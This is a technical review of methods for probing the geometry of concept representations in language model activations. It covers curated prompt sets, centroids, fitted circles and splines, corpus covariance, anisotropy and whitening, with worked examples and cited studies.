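# Methods for probing the geometry of concept representations in language models

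## Activations, concepts, and the meanings of local and global

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers that have no labels saying what they represent. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, treat each list as the coordinates of a point and study how the points are arranged. For example, they check whether the points for "Monday" lie near those for "Tuesday", or whether the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". They use the results to find out what information a model holds at some stage of its computation, and sometimes to change its output by moving the points. In this literature, a concept is roughly any property of a text that can vary while the rest stays the same, such as its language, the sex of the person it describes,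 or the day it mentions.

### From text to a cloud of points

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in *Speech and Language Processing* as the standard architecture for large language models, each layer revises the vector at every token, using that token and the ones before it. An activation is the vector that one layer produces at one token. *VASAE* (2026), a paper on naming directions inside models, gives the sizes of two models that appear often in this field. GPT-2-small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation.

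If a tokenizer cuts "On Monday, she missed her train." into eight tokens, Llama-3.1-8B produces 8 × 32 = 256 activations, and a researcher has to decide which of them to treat as the model's representation of Monday. Because the model works from left to right, the activation at "Monday" can depend only on "On Monday", while the activation at the full stop can depend on the whole sentence. The researcher must also choose how to represent a word that spans several tokens. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) averages the activations of the pieces.

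Each activation is a point, and many activations form a cloud. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) puts the seven day names into 20 templates, such as the sentence about the train. The resulting 140 prompts give 140 points in a 4,096-dimensional space at any one layer and position. The arithmetic in this space is the same as in two dimensions, although nobody can picture it.

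### A worked example in two dimensions

Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers, and four prompts read at the day name. The values are invented.

| Prompt | Activation |
|---|---|
| On Monday | (1, 0) |
| Last Monday | (5, 2) |
| On Tuesday | (0, 2) |
| Last Tuesday | (4, 4) |

"On …" and "Last …" are templates, and Monday and Tuesday are concept values. The centroid of Monday is the average of its two activations, (3, 1), and the centroid of Tuesday is (2, 3). Subtracting the Monday centroid from the Tuesday centroid gives (−1, 2). This difference in means is a common estimate of a concept direction. Here, adding it to either Monday activation gives exactly the Tuesday activation from the same template. The template direction from "On" to "Last" is (4, 2) for both days.

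Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths: cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|). It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. For the day direction and the template direction, the numerator is (−1 × 4) + (2 × 2) = 0, so they are perpendicular. For the two centroids, the cosine is 9 / (√10 × √13), or about 0.79, when their vectors start at the origin. It is −1 when the vectors start at the average of all four points, (2.5, 2).

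The covariance matrix records how the coordinates vary together. Here its rows are (4.25, 1.5) and (1.5, 2). The first coordinate has variance 4.25, the second has variance 2, and the positive covariance of 1.5 means that they tend to rise together. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses this matrix to find the perpendicular directions along which the cloud is most spread out, in order. The first component is (2, 1), with variance 5, and the second is (−1, 2), with variance 1.25. So 80% of the variance lies along the template direction and 20% along the direction that separates the days. Because PCA ranks directions by variance, the direction for the concept a researcher is studying may rank well below the first.

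Cosines and PCA also depend on how one measures length. Halving the first coordinate of every point changes the cosine between the day and template directions from 0 to 0.51 and rotates the first principal component 16 degrees away from the template direction. The difference in means still leads from Monday to Tuesday. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the general point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that PCA and cosines need an inner product, the rule that fixes lengths and angles, while a difference in means does not. This dependence matters because training does not fix the inner product, at least at the last layer. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that one can stretch the final activations and make a compensating change to the vectors that represent output words without changing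 any predicted probability.

A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space through the origin. If it is shifted, it is called an affine subspace. A manifold can be curved. For example, a circle is a manifold that needs a plane to contain it, but a single number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it.

### Directions or curved surfaces

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space. Its best-known precursor is the 2013 finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Park and colleagues distinguish three versions of the hypothesis. In the first, the differences between matched pairs of words all lie along one line. In the second, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, is enough to read off the concept. In the third, adding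 a fixed vector changes that concept in the output and leaves the others alone. Evidence for one version is not necessarily evidence for the others, since a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes strong and weak versions of the hypothesis. The strong version holds that all the features a network uses are directions, so counterexamples count against it. The weak version, that some of them are, is nearly impossible to refute because any feature that fails the test may not be one of those it covers. The survey proposes a more specific claim, that for a given model, layer, concept and distribution of inputs, a linear map can recover the concept from the activations with an average error below a stated tolerance. The result can still depend on how the concept is defined.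 In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy when classifying discs as black or white, and 99% when classifying them as "mine" or "yours".

Days of the week are the standard counterexample to the strong version. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in calendar order around a circle. A line cannot do this, because Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday. They count a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. But the circle still lies in a flat plane, so much of the linear view still holds. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), argued that "linear" had been used for two claims: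 that features are one-dimensional, and that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He considered the second claim much deeper, and a circle can satisfy it.

The manifold hypothesis also gives meaning to the shape of a representation. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a set of values with distances between them, and assumes a continuous one-to-one match between those values and directions in activation space. A timeline should then produce a curve, and a yearly cycle should produce a loop. After a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations into a few learned directions) isolated the year information in GPT-2-small, the years 1900 to 1999 lay along a bent curve in almost perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99). *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry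 of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fitted smooth curves through centroids in Llama-3.1-8B. For months, distance along the curve correlated at 0.89 with the corresponding distance between the model's output distributions, compared with 0.53 for straight-line distance.

Seven centroids in a ring do not show that the representation is a continuous curve, though. The fitting procedure supplies the points between Tuesday and Wednesday, and the theory of Modell and colleagues predicts seven separate points for a concept with seven separate values. Olah suggested testing for continuity by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between the two days. Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test, with 22 clock times in the frame "It was {time} on {day}." The time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, where neighbouring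 days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. For days of the week, seven separate states arranged in a circle now look more likely than a continuous ring. Concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, may well behave differently, but Gupta and colleagues did not test any.

### Three meanings of local and global

Authors in this field use "local" and "global" for several contrasts, and a good many overstated conclusions come from sliding between them.

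Local and global can describe scale within the cloud of activations. Local structure is the arrangement of activations inside a small neighbourhood, and global structure is the arrangement of distant groups relative to one another. For example, points spread evenly around a circle lie almost on a straight line within any short arc, so their intrinsic dimension is one. Over the whole circle, the variance divides equally between two perpendicular directions, so the participation ratio is two. This ratio is the squared sum of the variances along the principal components divided by the sum of their squares. For the four points in the table, it is 6.25² / (5² + 1.25²), or about 1.5. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) uses it to track dimensionality from layer to layer. Both values for the circle are correct; estimators based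 on distances between neighbours aim to recover the one, and summaries of the covariance the two. Haim and McNamee call any measure on pairs of activations "local", however far apart the pair may be, so it is worth checking each paper's definition.

Another distinction is between variation within one concept value and the arrangement of different values. The activations for "Monday" form a cloud, which can be large. Gupta and colleagues found that in ordinary web text, the activations for a single day scattered over 0.65 of the ring's radius, while adjacent days were only 0.90 of a radius apart. Most of this scatter was common to all seven days. When they swapped the other six day names into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius and seven clean clusters appeared. The days therefore kept a stable arrangement relative to one another,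 even though the position of each day varied between excerpts.

Context does not always move concepts together this closely. Hu and colleagues took about 1,000 varied words and recorded how each one's activation shifted between a neutral template and others that asked about things such as its sensory properties. According to their dispersion figures, the shifts typically pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from their average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions. Each shift therefore combined a component shared across the vocabulary with one specific to the word. The seven day names may move together more closely because they are nearly interchangeable in a sentence.

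The remaining contrast is range of validity, or whether a result holds on one kind of text or on every kind. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, an older set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on one test by vector arithmetic but fewer than 30% on a larger and more varied one. Range of validity is independent of geometric scale. For example, a ring of twelve month centroids is global structure even if every prompt behind it used the same sentence, though it is then unknown whether the ring exists outside that sentence. Some researchers also sort concepts themselves into global, dataset-level and local ones.

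### Two kinds of sample

A curated prompt set consists of prompts that a researcher has written or selected so that one concept varies and the rest stays as constant as possible. The 140 weekday prompts are one example. Another is the Months task, which Haim and McNamee adopt from Engels and colleagues. Each of its 144 prompts begins with "Let's do some calendar math" and combines one of twelve starting months with one of twelve intervals. Such sets are easy to produce, the label of every activation is known, and a difference between two centroids has few possible causes. However, the prompts cover a tiny part of what the model processes in use, and the template affects every activation.

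A corpus sample consists of activations from ordinary text that was not written to isolate a concept. *VASAE* uses 20,000 training sequences of up to 128 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which yields up to 2.6 million activations per layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers can also filter a corpus for one concept. Gupta and colleagues searched 574,217 web documents and kept 49,678 excerpts of exactly 16 tokens that end in a day name. Corpus samples show where activations fall in real use, but topic, style, grammar and other features that often accompany the concept vary along with it, and the researcher has to separate them afterwards. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods of locating a concept, which requires both kinds of text. Eight of the methods learn from text collected for the concept, and two learn from the Pile, a general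 corpus.

Centroids, covariances and principal components are computed only from the sampled activations, so they depend on the choice of inputs. Two studies of the same model can therefore use "the centroid for Wednesday" to mean different things. Wurgaft and colleagues average over arithmetic questions whose answer is Wednesday, while Gupta and colleagues average over sentences that mention Wednesday. The seven day names receive 74% of the next-token probability at the point where the answer is due in the arithmetic prompts, but only 2% at the end of Gupta and colleagues' third-person sentences.

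In the small example, likewise, dropping the two "Last" prompts changes the first principal component from the template direction, which explained 80% of the variance, to the day direction, which explains all of it. The clock-time prompts of Gupta and colleagues gave a very similar result. When the hour varied as well as the day, the first principal component tracked the hour, and the ring of weekdays appeared only in the second and third components.

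## Building a small curated prompt set

To build a curated prompt set, researchers usually first name the concept and its values, then choose a contrast and hold wording and length fixed. They then pick a token position and a layer, average the activations for each value, and fit a direction, a subspace or a curve to the averages.

### From a concept to a set of centroids

The day of the week has seven values that everyone agrees on, but many concepts have less clearly defined values, and some cannot vary independently of other quantities. In 23 × 17 = 391, for instance, the last digit of the answer is the last digit of 3 × 7 = 21, so no set of correct multiplications can vary that digit while holding the product of the units digits fixed. Before any experiment, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, listed the other quantities that could account for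 each of 46 arithmetic concepts. Such a list is worth writing in advance for any concept, because it is much harder to draw up honestly once a shape has appeared in the results.

The contrast is the comparison the result will describe, such as Tuesday against Monday, or a model playing a doctor against the same model with no role. The two sides should match in everything else. In the two-dimensional example above, if a researcher had collected only "On Monday" and "Last Tuesday", the difference would be (4, 4) − (1, 0) = (3, 4), which is the day direction (−1, 2) plus the template direction (4, 2). The researcher could not tell from these two activations alone that the difference mixed the two directions.

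Token length matters because a word that splits into two tokens shifts every later token by one position. Gupta and colleagues used three models whose tokenizers keep each day name whole. The phrases they put before the day were all two tokens long, whether they concerned time ("late night") or not ("notably dusty"). Kumar and colleagues left out the newline after the equals sign because they wanted to read the final token, and the newline would have taken that position.

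The token position where an activation is read determines what information it can contain. In prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Engels and colleagues read the activation at "Monday". They found that the model copies the starting day to the final token around layers 15 to 17, and that changing the day's representation at its original token has much less effect after that. A study of the same prompts at layer 25 would therefore need to read the activation at a different token.

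If a researcher searches 32 layers and reports the one with the tidiest circle, the result is partly due to selection. In *PersonaManifold*, a study of the roles that models can play, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) chose a layer by scoring the candidates on 200 personas set aside for that purpose. Kumar and colleagues fixed five layers at similar relative depths in every model and reported results for all five.

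The centroid of value v is then μ_v = (1/n_v) Σ x_i, where the sum runs over the n_v activations for v. If the prompts vary independently, the random error of a centroid is about 38% of the scatter of single activations with 7 prompts, and 18% with 30, the minimum that Kumar and colleagues accept. But averaging only reduces the effect of features that vary across the prompts. Averaging seven prompts from one template can average out the effect of the interval in "two days from", but not the effect of the template, which is the same in all seven.

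### Fitting a direction, a subspace or a curve

For two values A and B, the difference in means is d = μ_B − μ_A. If the prompts come in n matched pairs, d is also the average of the differences within pairs, d = (1/n) Σ (x_i^B − x_i^A). The individual differences show whether the concept shifts every prompt in the same way. If they point in widely different directions, d describes few of the pairs well.

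When a concept's values have an order, their mean activations may lie on a curve, and a difference in means gives only the straight line between two points on it. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of integers drawn from normal distributions with means between 300 and 700. The activations traced a curve as the mean rose. The vector μ_700 − μ_300 joins the ends of the curve, but its midpoint lies off it. A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 also became less accurate the further along the curve they applied it. So it helps to compute the differences between neighbouring values as well as between the extremes, and to check whether they are parallel.

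To find a concept's subspace, Kumar and colleagues subtract the overall mean from each centroid, weight the result by the square root of that centroid's share of the prompts, and find the directions along which the weighted centroids vary most. They keep a direction only if its strength exceeds the 99th percentile of the strengths obtained from 1,000 random shuffles of the labels. A concept with V values can yield at most V − 1 directions.

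Engels and colleagues fitted a circle instead. They reduced the activations to five principal components and used least squares to find the linear map that best sends the activations for day number α to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). The reduction guards against overfitting. In the full space, a linear map can send seven linearly independent centroids to a circle in any order, so a perfect fit would not be evidence of circular structure. Five dimensions still leave a good deal of freedom. The top two principal components are more convincing evidence, because they show a circle at many layers and PCA computes them without using the order of the days.

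Wurgaft and colleagues give a full recipe for a curve:

1. Run PCA on the activations from all prompts and keep 64 dimensions. For their 49 weekday prompts this discards nothing, since 49 points vary in at most 48 directions.
2. Average the reduced activations for each value.
3. Give each centroid a coordinate u. For letters and ages, u is the place in the sequence. For days and months, it is the angle of the centroid in the plane of the first two principal components.
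4. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth chain of cubic polynomials, to each dimension as a function of u. A cyclic concept takes a periodic spline, which closes on itself, and a sequence takes one with open ends.
5. To measure distance along the curve, cut the stretch between two centroids into 150 pieces and add up their lengths.

This curve passes through every centroid whatever the data look like, so a close fit is not evidence for the curve. As a check, Gupta and colleagues computed the shortest closed tour through the seven centroids and found that it follows the calendar. Seven points have 360 possible closed orders, so a random arrangement would pass this check once in 360 times. The result supports the order of the days but not the curve's path between them. To test that path, one can leave out a value and predict it from the others. Sarfati and colleagues did this with probes, estimating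 the probe for a mean of 350 from its neighbours at 300 and 400.

### Four designs

| Design | Example | Size | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs or sets | Gupta and colleagues | Seven versions of each web excerpt | Shared context cancels | Swapped text can be unnatural |
| Values swept through one template | Engels and colleagues | 49 and 144 prompts | Every combination occurs | Only one context |
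| Many sentences per value | Kirsanov and colleagues | Five categories for each of three labels | Shows the spread within a value | Wording can differ between values |
| Large pool that varies one factor | Xu and colleagues | About 2,000 personas × 40 questions | Enough values to study neighbourhoods | No agreed order or distances |

Matched pairs suit a concept with two values, and datasets of true and false statements often use them. They give the cleanest direction for the fewest prompts. However, two centroids always lie on a line, so a pair can't reveal whether a concept's representation is curved. Using the full set of values, as Gupta and colleagues did with all seven days of the week, removes this limit.

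The best-known circles come from filling one template with different values. Besides the Months task described earlier, Engels and colleagues used a version with seven days and seven intervals. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 day questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about as many as guessing among the valid answers would give, even though it also has circular representations of days and months. A circle therefore doesn't show that a model can do calendar arithmetic. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues replaced the position on the circle with that of another day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

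That result doesn't show how the model adds. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges months in a circle but doesn't add by moving around it. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for other sums, then converts 14 to February. The two findings are compatible, even setting aside that the models differ, because changing a point on the circle can change which month the model takes as its input, whatever method it uses to add.

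Kumar and colleagues used the same design on a much larger scale. Their set has all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and 3,023 multiplications, each after the instruction "Output ONLY a number." They read the activation at the equals sign in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, and kept only the problems the model answered correctly. For each concept, they then asked whether its value can be decoded, what shape the activations form, whether the shape belongs to that concept or to a related one, and whether the output depends on it.

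Without preprocessing, 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept were decodable. The best-fitting shape was usually a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the value) or a torus (the product of two circles). A shape counted as inherited if its statistical advantage over a smooth curve without cycles did not grow after the related concepts were removed. By that rule, 81% of 1,330 shapes were inherited, and only 46 cases passed all four tests.

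The 81% is partly due to a strict rule that counts a representation as inherited if it is the sum of its related concepts. The cases also overlap heavily, because the same concept recurs at five layers and under three kinds of preprocessing. Even so, none of the 217 shapes for answer digits and carries belonged to the concept itself, as expected if the shapes follow from the numbers that produced those digits and carries. Finding a clean helix for the last digit of an answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate helix for that digit.

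Using many sentences per value gives each value a cloud of points instead of a single point. For *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) had a language model write sentences that each carry three labels, for sentiment, topic and intent, with five categories per label. The researchers could use the same sentences to study all three concepts, and could measure the radius and participation ratio of each category. The drawback is less control over how the sentences differ. If the angry sentences are shorter than the joyful ones, or more often about work, the centroids will reflect that too. Crossing the labels helps separate sentiment from topic, but doesn't control for unlabelled properties such as length.

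*PersonaManifold* is an example of a large pool. It contains about 1,500 short descriptions of people and 500 literary characters, each of which served as an instruction to the model. For persona i and question j, Xu and colleagues took the activation h_ij at the last token of the model's reply, subtracted the activation h_0j from a reply without a persona, and averaged over the 40 questions:

x_i = (1/40) Σ_j (h_ij − h_0j).

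The questions describe situations, such as finding an envelope of cash in a hotel hallway. Personas have no natural order along which to fit a spline, so Xu and colleagues linked each persona to its nearest neighbours. They rescaled directions according to how much personas vary along them locally, then measured distance as the shortest path through the links. They estimated an intrinsic dimension of 15 to 23 across three models. They tested the distances by using them to predict which of two personas behaves more like a third. In Llama-3.1-8B, path distance gave the right answer 68.2% of the time and straight-line distance 62.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. A flat distance that only rescales the directions reached 64.3%, so about a third of the gain over straight-line distance does not require curvature.

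Xu and colleagues also reported that professional personas sit in regions of positive curvature, where neighbourhoods converge, and fictional characters in regions of negative curvature. The difference remained when they compared personas in equally dense regions. But the literary characters came from a separate dataset, and the researchers favoured those with rare combinations of traits, so the curvature may partly reflect how the characters were selected. The baseline also has a weakness, because the two replies answer the same question with different text, and x_i can therefore include habits of wording and the way a reply ends. Because each persona is a single average, the analysis cannot show how far it moves from one conversation to another.

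### How prompt sets go wrong

A common fault in prompt sets is that the probed token gives away the answer. At the word "Monday", part of the activation is the model's stored vector for that word, which is the same in every prompt. If the activations for the days of the week form a ring, the ring may therefore exist before the model has processed any context. A ring that is complete in the earliest layers and hardly changes when the rest of the sentence does comes from the model's vocabulary and isn't evidence of how the model interprets the sentence.

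Just before an answer, the activation increasingly lines up with the output vector of the word the model is about to produce, so the geometry of the outputs can be mistaken for the geometry of a concept. A structure probably has this origin if it appears only in the last layers and disappears when the output direction of the answer is removed. When Kumar and colleagues removed this direction, the share of shapes that belonged to their own concept went from 18% to 20%. Erasing the decodable directions also did the most damage at the middle layer in five of the six model-task pairs. Their shapes are therefore unlikely to reflect only the geometry of the outputs.

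Centroids may also separate because the values differ in token count or frequency, for example if some month names take two tokens and others one, or if some are much rarer in the training text. Colouring the centroids by token count and by frequency can show whether a leading component correlates with either. A list of unrelated words with the same token counts and frequencies is a good control, because it should not reproduce the shape.

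Removing awkward values can also skew the prompt set. Kumar and colleagues required every answer to be a single token in all three models, which cut 10,000 multiplications to 3,023 and favoured small products. Some values also occur far more often than others. Among additions of numbers from 0 to 99, the sum 0 occurs once and the sum 99 occurs 100 times. Requiring at least 30 problems per value excludes every sum below 29 or above 169, which is 58 of the 199 possible sums, even for a model that makes no mistakes, so any shape fitted to "the sum" describes only the middle of the range.

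A template can change the geometry being measured, so someone who uses only one can mistake its effects for properties of the concept. Kirsanov and colleagues presented the same sentences in a bare template, after an instruction that listed the categories, and after worked examples. The examples made the sentiment categories easier to separate in the averaged activations of the sentence, from the early and middle layers on, but the instruction did not. At the final token, both helped, the examples more so. Mislabelling the examples made little difference to the sentence activations, so the effect there came mainly from having similar sentences in the prompt.

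Researchers can't detect this fault in a set with one template, because every activation shares that template. With several templates, they can fit the direction or curve separately for each and compare the results. If the activations group more strongly by template than by value, or if the fitted directions differ, the template accounts for part of the measured geometry.

The way values combine can also produce a shape. Wurgaft and colleagues, for example, use month questions that pair twelve starting months with intervals of one to seven months, and they average the activations by answer. The December centroid covers starting months from May to November, and the January centroid covers June to December, so neighbouring answers share six of their seven starting months. Even if the activations contained only the starting month, stored as twelve perpendicular directions of equal length with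 no calendar order, averaging by answer would still put the twelve centroids on a perfect ring in calendar order, in a plane that holds 80% of their variance.

That calculation does not show that the reported ring is an artefact. The weekday questions use all seven intervals, so the prompts for each answer include every starting day, and the ring appears there too. Wurgaft and colleagues also shifted the model's answers by steering along the curves. But the month ring on its own is weaker evidence than it looks. Engels and colleagues avoid the overlap by using a twelve-by-twelve grid. With an incomplete grid, researchers can correct for the overlap by estimating the effects of the starting month and the answer together before plotting any centroids.

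### What a curated set can and cannot establish

A well-built set shows that a structure exists when the context is held fixed. A full statement of the result therefore includes the model, layer, token position and template, and so Kumar and colleagues treat all their verdicts as conditional on one prompt. Such a result can still be important. For example, the weekday circle is evidence against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, even if circles turn out to be rare.

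A curated set cannot show how common or prominent a structure is, because the researcher chose what would vary. The day of the week may rank very differently among the principal components of activations for 49 weekday questions than it would for ordinary text. Similarly, researchers cannot estimate how many concepts the model represents as circles by counting the circles they find among hand-picked concepts.

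A small prompt set also cannot show that the structure holds in other contexts, and a fit can be specific to the conditions in which it was made. Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the weekday prompts at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, where editing it strongly shifted the balance between the original and new answers (an average logit difference of −2.58, with lower values meaning a stronger effect). The same circle had almost no effect at layer 6 (0.029). A plane found with a sparse autoencoder did slightly worse at layer 8 (−2.01) but still worked at layer 6 (−2.32). This is a single comparison across layers rather than contexts, but it shows that the best fit to a small set may not generalize best. Adding templates lets a study test more contexts, but only those the researchers thought to include.

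## Estimating geometry from a large corpus

Researchers can use ordinary text to estimate how much a concept contributes to a model's activations in normal use, which they cannot do with a curated prompt set. They choose the text, decide which tokens to keep and how much weight to give each word, and record the activations at one layer. They then estimate the mean and covariance of this cloud of activations and break it down into directions or regions.

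### Choosing the text and the tokens

The estimate depends on the text used, so a covariance estimated from Wikipedia may be a poor guide to conversations or code. Many researchers use the Pile because it mixes web pages, books, academic papers and code. Taking a few tokens from each of many documents also helps. Tokens in one article share its topic and style, so 2,000 tokens from a single article on cricket contain much less independent information than 2,000 tokens from 2,000 articles. Researchers often drop the first token of every sequence because in many models its activation has a much larger norm than the others and can dominate the covariance.

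Word frequency needs a decision too. According to Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, "the" makes up about 5.9% of English text, while "isotropy" occurs about 3.5 times in 100 million words. A sample of 100 million words would therefore contain nearly six million activations for "the" and three or four for "isotropy". If every token counts equally, the mean is

μ = Σ_w p(w) μ_w,

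where p(w) is the frequency of word w and μ_w is its average activation. If a researcher first averages the activations for each word and then takes a plain average over words, each word counts once, however rare it is. The two samples look very different. When Yokoi and colleagues drew words from a vocabulary list they got "scintillation", "rubato" and "monocyte", and when they drew from running text they got "the", "of" and "four".

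GloVe, an older method, gives each word one fixed vector. Whitening these vectors (a rescaling explained below) with every word counted equally raised the score on a standard test of sentence similarity from 46.2 to 52.2. Weighting the words by frequency raised it to 66.9. Keeping every token's activation already weights words by frequency, so the result is mainly a warning for anyone who reduces a corpus to one average per word before measuring its geometry.

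The right weighting depends on whether a study aims to describe the text or the vocabulary. Some studies may reasonably cap the number of activations per word, but the covariance then describes neither exactly, and readers need to know the cap to interpret it.

Rare words also determine how much compute and storage are needed. Collecting 100 occurrences of a word that appears 5 times per million tokens takes about 100 / 0.000005 = 20 million tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, one activation has 4,096 numbers, or 8,192 bytes at two bytes each, so storing all 20 million activations from one layer takes about 164 gigabytes. The word's 100 activations take less than one megabyte. It therefore takes much less compute and storage to search the text first and run the model only on passages that contain the word, as Gupta and colleagues did for the weekdays.

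The required corpus grows quickly when a study divides the occurrences further. If only a tenth of the word's uses are in questions, 100 examples in questions require 200 million tokens. A word as rare as "isotropy" requires about 2.9 billion tokens for even 100 occurrences of any kind. Rare words also cluster in documents about their subject, so 100 occurrences may come from a dozen documents and provide much less information than 100 independent examples.

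### Mean, covariance and anisotropy

A researcher who wants only the mean and covariance doesn't have to store the activations. It is enough to keep a running total of the activations x and another of the products x xᵀ, which is a table of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers. At the end,

μ = (1/N) Σ x_i and Σ_cov = (1/N) Σ x_i x_iᵀ − μμᵀ.

The covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With only 100 occurrences of a word, at least 3,997 of the 4,096 dimensions have no measured variance.

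These estimates usually show strong anisotropy, the tendency of activations to share a few dominant directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it in the early models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, using sentences in which the same words recur in different contexts. If activations pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine similarity between two random words would be zero. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer.

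A high cosine is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose the activations for "dog" in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the model represents "dog" in nearly the same way across those sentences, but if they average 0.99, two uses of "dog" differ more, on average, than two random words do. Ethayarajh corrected for this by estimating the random-word average in each layer from 1,000 randomly sampled word representations and subtracting it.

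A high average cosine between activations can come largely from their mean, μ. For activations of similar length, the average cosine is roughly |μ|² / (|μ|² + V), where V is the total variance. An average cosine of 0.6 therefore means that |μ|² is about 1.5 times the total variance, and subtracting the mean brings the average cosine close to zero. Subtracting the mean also removed the high cosine between the two centroids in the earlier four-point example.

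Subtracting the mean leaves the variances unequal, so a few directions can still account for most of the spread, and they may have little to do with the concept under study. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) shows that word frequency is strongly visible in the first two principal components of BERT and XLNet. If common and rare concept values separate along the first component, researchers should check whether word frequency explains the separation before giving the component a meaning.

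The clearest recent evidence comes from *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026), which compares 30 languages in nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The text comes from FLORES, a set of sentences translated into many languages, so differences in topic can't explain the results. In each layer, Meyer and Buys averaged the cosine similarity over 1,000 random pairs of tokens. They also used 5,000 tokens to compute IsoScore, which ignores the mean and equals 1 when the variance is the same in every direction.

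In the final layer of all nine models, languages with less training data had higher cosines and less evenly distributed variance, but the strength of the relationship varied widely. The rank correlation between the amount of data and the cosine was −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B but only −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B, which could easily arise by chance with 30 languages. The relationship sometimes reversed in earlier layers, with a correlation of +0.80 a quarter of the way through Gemma 3 4B.

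Meyer and Buys don't claim that the amount of data is the main cause. They estimated that amount from a public web corpus, because the models' developers have not published their training data. Amharic, the only language in the study not written in the Latin script, was a consistent outlier, but the result held when they left it out. Languages with little data may also differ in how finely the tokenizer splits their words and in the lexical diversity of the resulting tokens.

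Anisotropy also seems to have little effect on performance. Meyer and Buys trained the models further on ten African languages, with and without a penalty on high cosines. In Qwen3 8B, the final-layer cosine fell by 0.69 with the penalty and by 0.004 without it. The average benchmark score was 25.3% with the penalty and 25.2% without. The penalty also left IsoScore almost unchanged, which confirms that IsoScore and the cosine measure different properties. Meyer and Buys call the cosine "local" in the same loose sense as Haim and McNamee.

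### Whitening and the Park inner product

Whitening removes both the common mean and the uneven variances. For each activation, one computes

z = Σ_cov^(−1/2) (x − μ).

In practice this means subtracting the mean, finding the principal components, dividing the coordinate along each component by its standard deviation, and rotating back to the original axes. The whitened sample has variance 1 in every direction. Other whitening methods leave out the last rotation or use a different one. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), which whitens word vectors before testing them for social bias, uses this version because it moves the vectors as little as possible on average.

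In the earlier example, the activations for the four weekday prompts had a variance of 5 along the template direction and 1.25 along the day direction. Whitening divides the first coordinate by √5 and the second by √1.25, so the four points become the corners of a square. Changing the template, which moved an activation twice as far as changing the day before whitening, now moves it the same distance.

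Whitening also corrects for stretched coordinates. If we halve the first coordinate of every point, as before, and whiten the new points with their own covariance, the cosine between the two directions returns to 0. Yao and colleagues distinguish versions of the linear representation hypothesis by which representations each version treats as the same. In their terms, whitening treats two clouds as the same if an invertible linear map turns one into the other.

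Whitening has two drawbacks. The results depend on the reference sample, so whitening with Wikipedia text and whitening with computer code can give different cosines for the same pair of concepts. Whitening also magnifies directions with little variance, along with any estimation error in them. If one direction has a ten-thousandth of the variance of another, whitening stretches it 100 times as much.

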